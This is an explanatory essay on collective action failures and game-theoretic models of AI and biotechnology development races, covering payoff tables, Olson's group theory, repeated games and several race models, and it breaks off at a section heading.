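# Collective action failures and whether institutions can restrain dangerous technologies

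## Why groups fail to do what all their members want

A collective action problem arises when every member of a group would gain if all cooperated, but individual incentives or mistrust keep them from doing so. Overfishing and arms races are standard examples. The idea has roots in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century political philosophy and took its modern form in the economics and game theory of the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers have since applied it to dangerous technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that companies' incentives to develop AI responsibly may be weaker than ideal to begin with, and that competition may weaken them further.

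The usual remedy is an institution, meaning a lasting set of rules that changes what the parties know, gain or lose. Examples include laws, regulators, treaties, industry bodies and norms. Rules that work for fisheries may not work for a technology that is new, powerful and perhaps capable of irreversible harm. Even the simplest theory shows some of the reasons for doubt.

### Care or speed

Suppose two companies, A and B, are building rival AI systems. Each can be careful, which takes months of testing and delays some products, or it can be fast. For each outcome, we give each company a number that sums up everything it cares about, including its profits and its own risk of a disaster. In each cell, A's number comes first.

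| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A fast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 5 from speed. If B is fast, A gets 0 from care and 1 from speed. Speed is better for A either way, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 1, though each would have preferred the 3 from mutual care. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, going fast) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual speed is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

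Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tested it on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) stresses how little the argument assumes. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs. The argument does not require either company to be badly informed or suspicious of the other, and a friendly conversation does not help much, since a promise to be careful does not change the payoffs.

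*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this could happen in the AI industry. One company cuts its safety testing to deploy sooner, and the others match the cut to keep up. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions stay much the same. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats reliable individual systems as insufficient because better engineering of any single product does not remove this competitive pressure.

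The numbers change if each company fears a disaster enough that it would rather be careful alongside a careful rival than beat that rival to market.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if confident that the other will. If B is careful, A gets 4 from care and 3 from speed. If B goes fast, A gets 0 from care and 2 from speed. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both are careful and a worse one where both go fast. Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Care then yields 4p on average and speed yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so A does better by being careful only if p is above 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to be careful will go fast. The rival, reasoning the same way, will also go fast,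 and each gets 2, even though neither could have gained by going fast while the other was careful.

The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists five factors that favour cooperation: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. Trust is p, and the other four correspond to the payoffs in the table. Shared upside is the 4 that each company gets when both are careful, exposure is the 0 that a careful company gets when its rival is fast, advantage is the 3 that the fast rival gets, and shared downside is the 2 that each gets when both are fast. Changing any one of these payoffs by a single point in favour of care (to 5, 1, 2 or 1 respectively) lowers the confidence each company needs from 2/3 to 1/2. In this table, therefore, making joint recklessness worse for everyone works just as well as making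 joint care more rewarding.

Writers disagree about which game AI developers and governments face. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across the board) is faster and easier without regard for safety, and warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. This is the reasoning behind the first table. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma but rejects its payoffs. It argues that the case overrates the gains from winning and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so a clear-headed actor would not race even out of self-interest. If that is right, part of the danger comes from mistaken beliefs, because two parties who are really in an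 assurance game, or a game with even less conflict, can still reach a bad outcome by acting as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* counts such cases as collective action problems too, since false beliefs about one's own interest can lead to the same bad outcome as true ones.

Both developers might prefer a world in which both are fast to one in which both are careful. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this form: two fast players earn 2 each, and two careful players earn 1 each. The race as a whole becomes a dilemma only because risk builds up over the rounds. Two players who are always careful can expect 59, while two who are always fast can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster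 at the end, so mutual care is better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 per cent. This calculation counts only the players' own losses. Where most of the harm would fall on outsiders, or on people not yet born, the developers may have no collective action problem among themselves, and an institution that only helps them trust one another will not protect everyone else.

### Olson's arithmetic

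In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project would end if he didn't do his part. He thought a thousand neighbours would not manage it, since each "would lay the whole burden on others."

The economist Olson (1965) turned this observation into a theory in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily tend to act on it, even if all of them are rational and agree about the goal and how to reach it. Social scientists of his day commonly assumed that they would.

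Suppose an action costs 10 and produces a benefit of 40, which all members share equally whether or not they paid. In a group of two, a member who acts alone pays 10 and gets back 20, so she acts. In a group of ten she would get back only 4, so neither she nor anyone else acts, and the group forgoes a net gain of 30. The benefit is a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's use does not diminish it. A lower risk of catastrophe is another public good. Enjoying such a good without contributing is called free riding. Olson's general condition is that a member will provide the good alone if their share of the group's benefit exceeds the cost divided by that benefit, which here is 10/40, or one quarter. With equal shares, a member of a group of two or three will therefore act alone, a member of a group of four would only break even, and members of larger groups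 will not act alone.

How the benefit is divided matters more than the size of the group. If one member of the group of ten receives 30 per cent of the benefit, that member gets 12 for an outlay of 10 and will act alone, while the other nine ride free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he conceded that the word has unfortunate moral overtones.

Small groups whose members act independently tend to supply some of a collective good, but too little of it. Suppose safety work comes in units that cost 10 each, and that successive units bring the group 40, 30, 18 and 12. The group should buy all four. In a group of two, a member who keeps half of each benefit gets 20, 15, 9 and 6, and so stops after the second unit. The other member has no reason to buy the third either. Bargaining can close the gap. In the dictionary article *collective action*, Olson (2008)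 reasoned that two large firms have an incentive to keep bargaining until they reach the best joint outcome, provided they have time to bargain, a condition that matters for a fast-moving technology.

Olson sorted groups by how well they can provide a shared good without outside help. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member does, but the group is small enough for members to notice who is contributing, and it may provide the good if they coordinate. A "latent" group is so large that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone. Its members won't contribute without what he called selective incentives, which reward or punish individuals according to whether they contributed. Examples are taxes backed by penalties and the closed shop, a rule that only trade union members may hold the job.

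Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are few and can watch one another, so they belong with the privileged or intermediate groups. The public that would suffer from a disaster is about as latent as a group can be, with billions of members who would each receive a tiny fraction of the benefit of campaigning for restraint. Olson expected this asymmetry to favour small, well-placed interests in politics, and noted that consumers and taxpayers are mostly unorganised. The small number of developers therefore makes an agreement among them conceivable, but it also suggests that they will be better represented than the public when a legislature considers restraining them.

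### When one member can spoil or supply the whole

Olson's calculations add contributions together, but the economist Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that many public goods do not work that way. If three developers put 5, 3 and 1 units of effort into safety and the good depends on total effort, the group has 9 units of safety. If it depends on the weakest member, as with a sea wall that each landowner builds along his own stretch of coast, the group has 1. If it depends on the best single effort, the group has 5.

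The incentives also differ. When the weakest member sets the level of supply, a member who shirks immediately gets less of the good and cannot count on anyone else to make up the difference. Effort beyond the lowest contribution is wasted, so each member wants to match the others, much as in the assurance game. With best-shot goods, each member can hope that somebody else will do the job. Hirshleifer showed that under-provision is therefore considerably milder for weakest-link goods than for goods that depend on the total contribution, and worse for best-shot goods. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in floods and sieges, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction on people who moved in turn and reported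 strong confirmation for all three kinds of good.

A dangerous technology involves three kinds of public good. Safety research as a whole grows roughly with total effort. A vaccine against an engineered virus is a best-shot good, and so is a technique for making AI systems safe, provided the discoverer shares it. Containment is a weakest-link good, because one laboratory that lets a pathogen escape undoes the care of all the others.

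Hirshleifer's result offers little reassurance in that last case, because it assumes that each member values the good and has the means to provide its own link. A laboratory director who thinks the danger is imaginary sees no benefit in matching other laboratories' precautions, and no extra effort by them can compensate. Weakest-link goods therefore require help or pressure directed at the least careful member, who is often the hardest for outsiders to reach.

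### The shadow of the future

Companies and states usually deal with each other more than once, which changes the first game considerably. Suppose A and B play it round after round with no known end, and each is careful until the other is fast, then fast for ever. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a company gives to a payoff one round away compared with the same payoff today. A company that stays careful gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − w) in total. A company that switches to fast while the other is careful gets 5 once and 1 in every round afterwards, worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both totals by (1 − w) shows that staying careful is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, or w ≥ 0.5.

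At a weight of 0.9, care is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.3, care is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4. Cheating is worth more whenever the weight is below a threshold, which is the immediate gain from cheating (5 − 3) divided by the gap between successful cheating and punishment (5 − 1), or 0.5. John Nash worked out the main points of this in the early 1950s, in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He saw that permanent punishment is an equilibrium strategy when the game has no fixed end, and that the weight can be read as either a discount rate or the probability of another round.

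The argument fails if both players know which round is last. They will both be fast in that round because nothing follows it. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they will be fast in that round too, and so on back to the first. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* sets out this reasoning. In practice, though, Flood and Dresher's two colleagues played a hundred rounds without settling into unconditional defection, and later experimenters also found more cooperation than the theory predicts.

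Even without a last round, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Both parties racing forever is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many other patterns. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* therefore does not accept infinite repetition as a satisfactory solution to the dilemma. *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, a forum essay, adds that some cooperative patterns favour one player more than another. Two parties who both want restraint can each insist on the version that suits them, punish each other for refusing it, and end in permanent defection.

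The 0.5 threshold also assumes that each company sees a breach after one round. If a company can be fast for two rounds before its rival notices, the condition becomes w² ≥ 0.5, and the required weight rises to about 0.71. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) emphasizes "recognition and control capabilities" for this reason. Reciprocity between states depends on their ability to tell cooperation from defection and to respond to defection.

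If one side can win a race outright, the threat of retaliation weakens, because the winner can no longer be punished. Suppose a single fast round has a chance q of putting the sprinter permanently ahead, so that it collects 5 in every later round whatever its rival does. The condition for care becomes w(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. With q at 0.3, the required weight is again about 0.71. Once q reaches one half, the threat of retaliation deters nobody, however patient. This happens whenever the players believe a decisive lead is possible, even if it is not.

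The risk of an irreversible disaster can weaken or strengthen a company's restraint, depending on who would cause the disaster. If a catastrophe may end the game for reasons that neither company controls, the future is worth less to both. A company that gives the future a weight of 0.6 and sees a one-in-five chance of such an ending in each round has an effective weight of 0.48, and it stops holding back. The risk of a disaster caused by a company's own haste encourages restraint, because it reduces what the company can expect to gain by rushing. This may be the best selfish reason for care. But reciprocity depends on later rounds, in which players punish cheats and correct mistakes, and there are none after an irreversible disaster. Formal models of technology races show how these pressures balance under particular assumptions.

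### What rules can change, and who can make them

An institution can change payoffs, most obviously through penalties. If it fines a company 3 for being fast in the first game, a fast company gets 2 against a careful rival and −2 against a fast one, while a careful company still gets 3 and 0. Being careful is now better in both cases, and if the companies believe the fine will be enforced, none of them ever pays it. An institution can also provide information through inspections and incident reports. These shorten the time a company can cheat without being detected, so cooperation requires less patience.

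Expectations are easier to change, but changing them helps only in the assurance game. There, a public standard that raises each company's confidence that the other will be careful from 60 to 70 per cent leads both to choose care over speed, without any penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by being fast even when it is certain its rival will be careful.

The two games also differ in whether it is safe to move first. If A visibly commits to care before B chooses, B also chooses care in the assurance game, so A risks nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, B chooses speed and A gets 0. A treaty that takes effect only after every party has ratified it removes the risk of being careful alone at the start, but does not reduce the temptation to cheat later.

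Rules can also reduce the number of players, for instance through licences or control over a scarce input. Each remaining player then gets a larger share of the benefit, and there are fewer to monitor. But this also concentrates power, and two firms that can agree to test their products properly can also agree to fix prices. Finally, as Oye recommended, rules can lengthen what game theorists call the shadow of the future, the influence that expected future dealings have on present choices. A common way to do this is to break one large commitment into many small steps, so that a player who cheats at any step gains less and risks losing the benefits of the later ones.

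All this requires someone who can enforce the rules, and for companies within one country that is the state. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument in 1651 that self-interested people do better under a sovereign strong enough to punish them all, because its penalties make it in each person's interest to obey. Olson gave a less flattering account, in which conquerors establish order because they can collect more tax from an orderly territory. On either account, the state already has the power to fine a reckless company, but it is uncertain whether a government will use it, because companies organise much better than the public does.

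States have no such power above them. The economist Barrett (1999) argued that a decentralised system may therefore be unable to sustain the efficient outcome for international public goods, and that in a one-round prisoner's dilemma decentralisation is "fatal to the collective good." Any restraint states agree to must be self-enforcing, meaning that each state complies because it would be worse off if it left or cheated. Rivalry between states can also weaken restraint within them. A government that could easily slow its own companies may decline to, arguing that a foreign rival's companies would carry on.

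Groups can also achieve order without a sovereign. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 review from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, de Neufville and Baum identify three kinds of solution in the literature: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned. The best-known evidence for self-organisation comes from Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared pastures and fisheries. De Neufville and Baum think all three can help with AI but doubt that any one of them can solve every problem. They also point out that races are not inherently dangerous but become so when a developer's interest in speed conflicts with the general interest in safety.

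Whether institutions can restrain a dangerous technology therefore depends on whom they must restrain, from what, for how long and how reliably. They might have to restrain three companies under one government, two rival powers, or every competent laboratory in the world. Delaying a product for another round of tests is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving it up. A six-month pause has to withstand only six months of temptation, whereas a ban on building a particular pathogen has to outlast the governments that agreed to it. The reliability required depends on the harm a breach could do. A rule with a 99 per cent chance of holding in any given year has only about a 60 per cent chance of holding for fifty years without a breach. That would be good for a fishing quota but poor for a ban on a weapon that needs to be used only once to do its damage.

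## Mathematical models of technology races

The payoff tables above treat care as a yes-or-no choice with fixed consequences. In mathematical models of technology races, developers choose how much safety to give up or how fast to move. The danger then depends on the number of rivals, what they know about one another and how much the winner gains. Fear of a disaster restrains the race in some models but not in others, depending on a few assumptions.

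### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works. A team with capability 1.2 and complete safety scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.5 and then has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than lowering safety does.

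A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, since the AI works with probability s and the team avoids the loss e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the extra risk in that case lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety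 level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts the five-team risk to 20 per cent.

Knowledge makes matters worse. With the same μ and e, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

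A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if it is weak and takes care if it is strong. The strongest team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the strongest team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then at most s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, so the leader can deter it by choosing s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and e at 1, the leader therefore accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

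The paper's warnings about disclosure and extra teams both have exceptions. Full disclosure can be safer than private knowledge when enmity (e) and the importance of skill (μ) are both low. For two teams with both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent with full disclosure and 78 per cent with private knowledge. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because at least one team is likely to be skilled enough to win without neglecting safety. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1 per cent for five.

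The practical advice for institutions is to merge teams and give them a stake in one another's success. The advice about secrecy is less certain, as Armstrong and colleagues partly acknowledge when they note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and never respond to what a rival does, so it leaves out whatever repeated dealings and monitoring might achieve.

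### When a safety rule would help

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a rule enforcing safety would leave developers better off. In their model, the race has W steps. A safe developer pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. Developers earn a small income each round and a large prize at the finish. An unsafe developer may lose everything to a setback, with probability p over the whole race, and an inspector may catch it in any round and wipe out that round's income. A third kind of developer starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move.

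Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate whoever is doing better, rather than calculating their best reply. The simulation shows which behaviour competition favours, and this can differ from the behaviour that would benefit the group most.

Suppose the race is short and the prize is much larger than any other payoff. Two safe developers racing each other earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe developers earn s(1 − p) each, where s is their speed relative to safe developers and p is the probability of a setback. When an unsafe developer races a safe one, the unsafe developer earns 2s(1 − p) and the safe one earns nothing. Safety is better for the group when 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s. Imitation favours safety only when a safe developer's total earnings against one safe and one unsafe opponent exceed what an unsafe developer would earn against the same two.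 This requires 1 + 0 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. If the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, developers choose haste and earn more as a group by doing so, so a safety rule would lower their average earnings. Above 78 per cent, developers become careful without a rule. Regulation helps them only between the two thresholds. At a risk of 60 per cent, for example, all would earn more by being careful, yet the population settles on haste. When more than two developers race, this middle zone grows, and the zone in which they become careful without a rule disappears, because a single reckless developer can take the prize.

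In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and developers who take precautions as long as their rivals do fare well. Safe development can then prevail even where the risk is so small that moving faster would bring greater benefits, and Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring in such cases. A regulator following their advice would need to know how far away the finish is, which nobody knows for advanced AI.

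Their measure of welfare is the developers' own average payoff. A variant in which all the racers share the setback leaves the short-race thresholds unchanged, but neither version includes a public that could be harmed. The middle zone is therefore best understood as the range in which the industry itself should want a rule, and everyone else should probably want one over a much wider range.

### Pacing together or racing together

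*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two rival firms that can observe and respond to each other. It examines when profit-maximising firms would practise pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so ten periods of racing add 10 units. A safety threshold marks the capability that current safety research can handle, and it rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises by 5 units in ten periods.

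If the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens given that it has not happened yet, stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger immediately. If the leading firm is 5 units above the threshold, it must wait ten periods for safety to catch up, and the disaster can still happen during that time.

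A firm's profit grows by a proportion α for each unit it adds to its own capability and shrinks by a proportion β for each unit its rival adds. Since α is larger than β, each firm's profit grows by α − β per unit when both advance together.

Suppose α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, so α − β = 0.04, and both firms start at the safety threshold. In one period a racing firm adds 1 unit and a pacing firm adds 0.5. If both pace, each gives up the profit growth from half a unit of joint progress, which is 0.5 × 0.04, or 2 per cent, but they avoid the hazard for that period. Pacing together is therefore at least as good as racing together when the hazard is at least 2 per cent per period. In general, the effective hazard must be at least (1 − g)(α − β). Because the hazard can rise during the race, the effective hazard is defined as the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same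 as it is under the actual, changing rate.

Slowing down alone costs more. A leader that drops back to the pace of safety while its rival races on also gives up half a unit, but the rival gives up nothing. The leader loses 0.5 × 0.10, or 5 per cent, which in general is (1 − g)α. The two cutoffs create three regions:

| Effective hazard per period | Which patterns are equilibria | Why |
|---|---|---|
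| Below 2% | Racing only | Racing together pays both firms more than pacing together |
| 2% to 5% | Racing and pacing | Restraint pays if the rival joins in, but not otherwise |
| Above 5% | Pacing only | A leader gains by slowing even if its rival never will |

The middle region is an assurance game, so two firms facing a 3 per cent hazard may need only confidence in each other to avoid a race. Firms in the top region need no institution to avoid one.

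In the bottom region, the firms have no collective action problem with each other. At a hazard of 1 per cent, the extra 2 per cent growth from racing outweighs the expected loss of profit, so they race, even though the chance of disaster over fifty periods is about 39 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would destroy, and note that firms that also weighed the losses to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

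Pacing also depends on how far safety has already fallen behind. If the hazard is 3 per cent and firms discount the future by 10 per cent per period, two level firms will wait at most about 2.6 periods for the threshold to catch up. At g = 0.5, racing past the threshold for 2.6 periods creates a gap that takes that long to close. After that, both prefer to keep racing even if the hazard per period has not changed, so firms that would have agreed to pace early in the race may refuse later.

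Faster safety research makes an agreement easier to reach. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 2.5 per cent, and a constant hazard of 3 per cent moves from the middle region to the top one. Governments could therefore make restraint more likely by paying for safety research, without regulating speed.

In this equilibrium, the firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader must at some point let it draw level before both settle into a safe pace. A leader may accept this in a model where only profits count, but it would be harder for a government that regards its country's lead as a matter of national security.

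### Hidden progress

AI companies usually have more capable systems in-house than they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag of L periods between developing a model and deploying it. The model becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create danger, only when the firm deploys it. During the lag, a firm can race while its rival still believes it is pacing, and build a lead of L(1 − g). The rival can race once it finds out, but cannot erase the lead.

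With a hazard of 3 per cent and the other numbers as before, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than about 4.8 periods. With a longer lag, a firm profits more from a secret lead than it loses in the race that follows. Firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is below the 2 per cent cutoff, but they can at every lag if it is above 5 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by admitting outside evaluators who track models before release.

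This is compatible with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which information raises the risk, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In the older model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and can respond only by deciding how much safety to give up. In the newer one, firms learn whether a rival is still holding back, and can stop holding back themselves if it isn't. A disclosure rule could reveal either kind of information or both. A leader that learns a competitor is a month behind might cut its testing short, whereas confirmation that nobody has sped up would reassure everyone. If so, evaluators should probably focus their reports on whether each company is keeping its commitments and reveal as little as possible about who is ahead.

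### A catastrophe that deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who are close to deploying AGI, and fear of disaster restrains neither of them. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system works and is worth V to that player, while the follower gets little or nothing. If the system fails, both players suffer the full loss D.

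Let π be 0.8, V 50, I 10 and D 400, and suppose the follower gains nothing. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 400 − 10 = −50, and the follower's is −80, so leading is better by 30. Both players bear the same expected loss of 80 from a disaster, so each wants to go first whenever πV is more than I, which here means whenever V is above 12.5. But deployment is worth its risks to the leader only when V is above 112.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling D to 800 raises the upper limit to 212.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which the players deploy at an expected loss.

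The difference from Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on Tan's assumption about the rival. The shared catastrophe cannot explain the difference alone, because a disaster ruins both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model too. Tan's player compares leading with following, but never with a world in which neither side deploys. This assumes that the rival is certain to deploy if the player waits, and that the rival's system is just as likely to fail. Tan defends the assumption on the ground that the race is already under way and the rival will accelerate by default.

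The result changes if the rival is not certain to deploy. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if this player holds back, and let the outcome be worth 0 if nobody deploys. The expected loss is 80q from waiting and 50 from deploying, so the player deploys only if q is above 62.5 per cent. With D at 800, the expected loss is 160q from waiting and 130 from deploying, and q must be above about 81 per cent. A larger catastrophe therefore makes the player more cautious, and its size is irrelevant to the decision only when q is 1.

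Tan's result is therefore best read as describing what happens once each side has stopped expecting the other to cooperate. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and can sustain cooperation if the harm from a misaligned AGI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first. Institutions that work by building confidence have to act while q is still in doubt. After that, institutions have to change the prize or the penalty.

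Tan considers two remedies. One is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system, so that it does not cancel out. To align private decisions with the two players' joint interest, the liability would have to equal 2D and be paid into escrow in advance. Tan concedes that this is impossible when D is the cost of global ruin, though smaller deposits would still help with survivable accidents. The other remedy is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize. In the example above, that share would have to be about 47 per cent, nearly an equal split.

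In the model, developers may also race because they want to prevent a disaster. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70. With D at 400, it believes that going first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 40, which is more than the deployment cost of 10, so it will want to go first however little AGI is worth. If each developer believes it is the more careful one, greater fear of a catastrophe makes both hurry. A safety assessment that both trusted might correct at least one of these beliefs.

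### Three laboratories and one rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the difference between racing and restraint. In the model, three laboratories develop AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 6 per cent.

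The model compares the hazard that a month of delay averts with the losses it causes. Delay usually lowers the total hazard because it gives safety research more time. Under a common rule, the only loss from delay is that rewards arrive later, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent a month. A laboratory acting alone counts only its own third of the hazard its speed creates, so a month of delay must avert three times as much hazard, 0.75 per cent, to be worthwhile. The laboratory also loses ground in the contest for commercial leadership, which adds 7.5 percentage points to this threshold. A racing laboratory therefore rejects any month of delay that averts less than about 8.3 per cent, some 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

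A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk only a little. If it slows to the pace set by the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three. Extra safety work also helps, but part of the gain is lost because the laboratories race faster. When every laboratory must spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the risk is still 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects no slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed.

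Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace on their own if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Gan presents these figures as an illustration. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that choice. The model therefore cannot test whether competition for a prize drives real companies. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest explains on average 44 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65 per cent.

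The model does produce the 69-month figure, but the result depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured, according to Gan (2026) in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. If safety research achieved nothing, even a common rule would not slow the laboratories, since delay would only prolong their exposure to danger. The figure also assumes that the three laboratories can wait as long as they like. If a foreign competitor limited them to 12 months of delay, the best common rule would take 30 months and leave a 47 per cent risk.

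### Which game is it?

Models that are built very differently agree on some points. The risk falls when losing the race is less harmful to the loser, whether through lower enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*, a guaranteed share in Tan's model or a weaker contest in Gan's. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* had listed low advantage and shared upside among its five factors without a formal model, and the formal models support including them. Additional competitors usually increase the risk, with the exceptions that Armstrong and colleagues found. These conclusions do not depend on any estimate of the danger, so a legislator could reasonably act on them now.

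Whether companies would keep to an agreement without penalties is harder to say, because it depends on numbers nobody knows. Gan cites two estimates of the danger from misaligned AI. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 per cent works out at a hazard of nearly 8 per cent a month over 18 months. A 2022 forecast gives a 25 per cent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, or about 0.4 per cent a year if spread evenly. The two estimates measure slightly different things, because the first assumes that a full-speed race is already under way. But if a period in the two-firm example above is a year, the lower estimate puts the firms in the region where only racing is stable, and the higher one puts them far into the region where a leader would slow down unprompted.

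Companies' behavior does not reveal why they race either. Those that race because they gain more by racing act the same way as those that would stop if they trusted one another, and both act like Tan's players, who no longer expect their rivals to cooperate. The difference would become visible only if each company received a credible assurance that the others would slow down. Companies in the middle region would then slow down too, while those that gain more by racing would try to pull ahead. No model can predict which would happen, but experimenters have begun to study how people behave in simplified versions of the race.

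## Models in which a single actor can cause the harm

In the race models, developers take risks because they want to win, but a dangerous technology can also cause harm without a race if many people can release it and one release is enough. Even if forty-nine of fifty laboratories agree to keep a dangerous method secret, the fiftieth can still publish it. Containment, the weakest-link good described earlier, has the same structure. An agreement among most of the parties might therefore prevent very little of the harm, although a similar agreement might save most of a fishery.

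### The most optimistic actor decides

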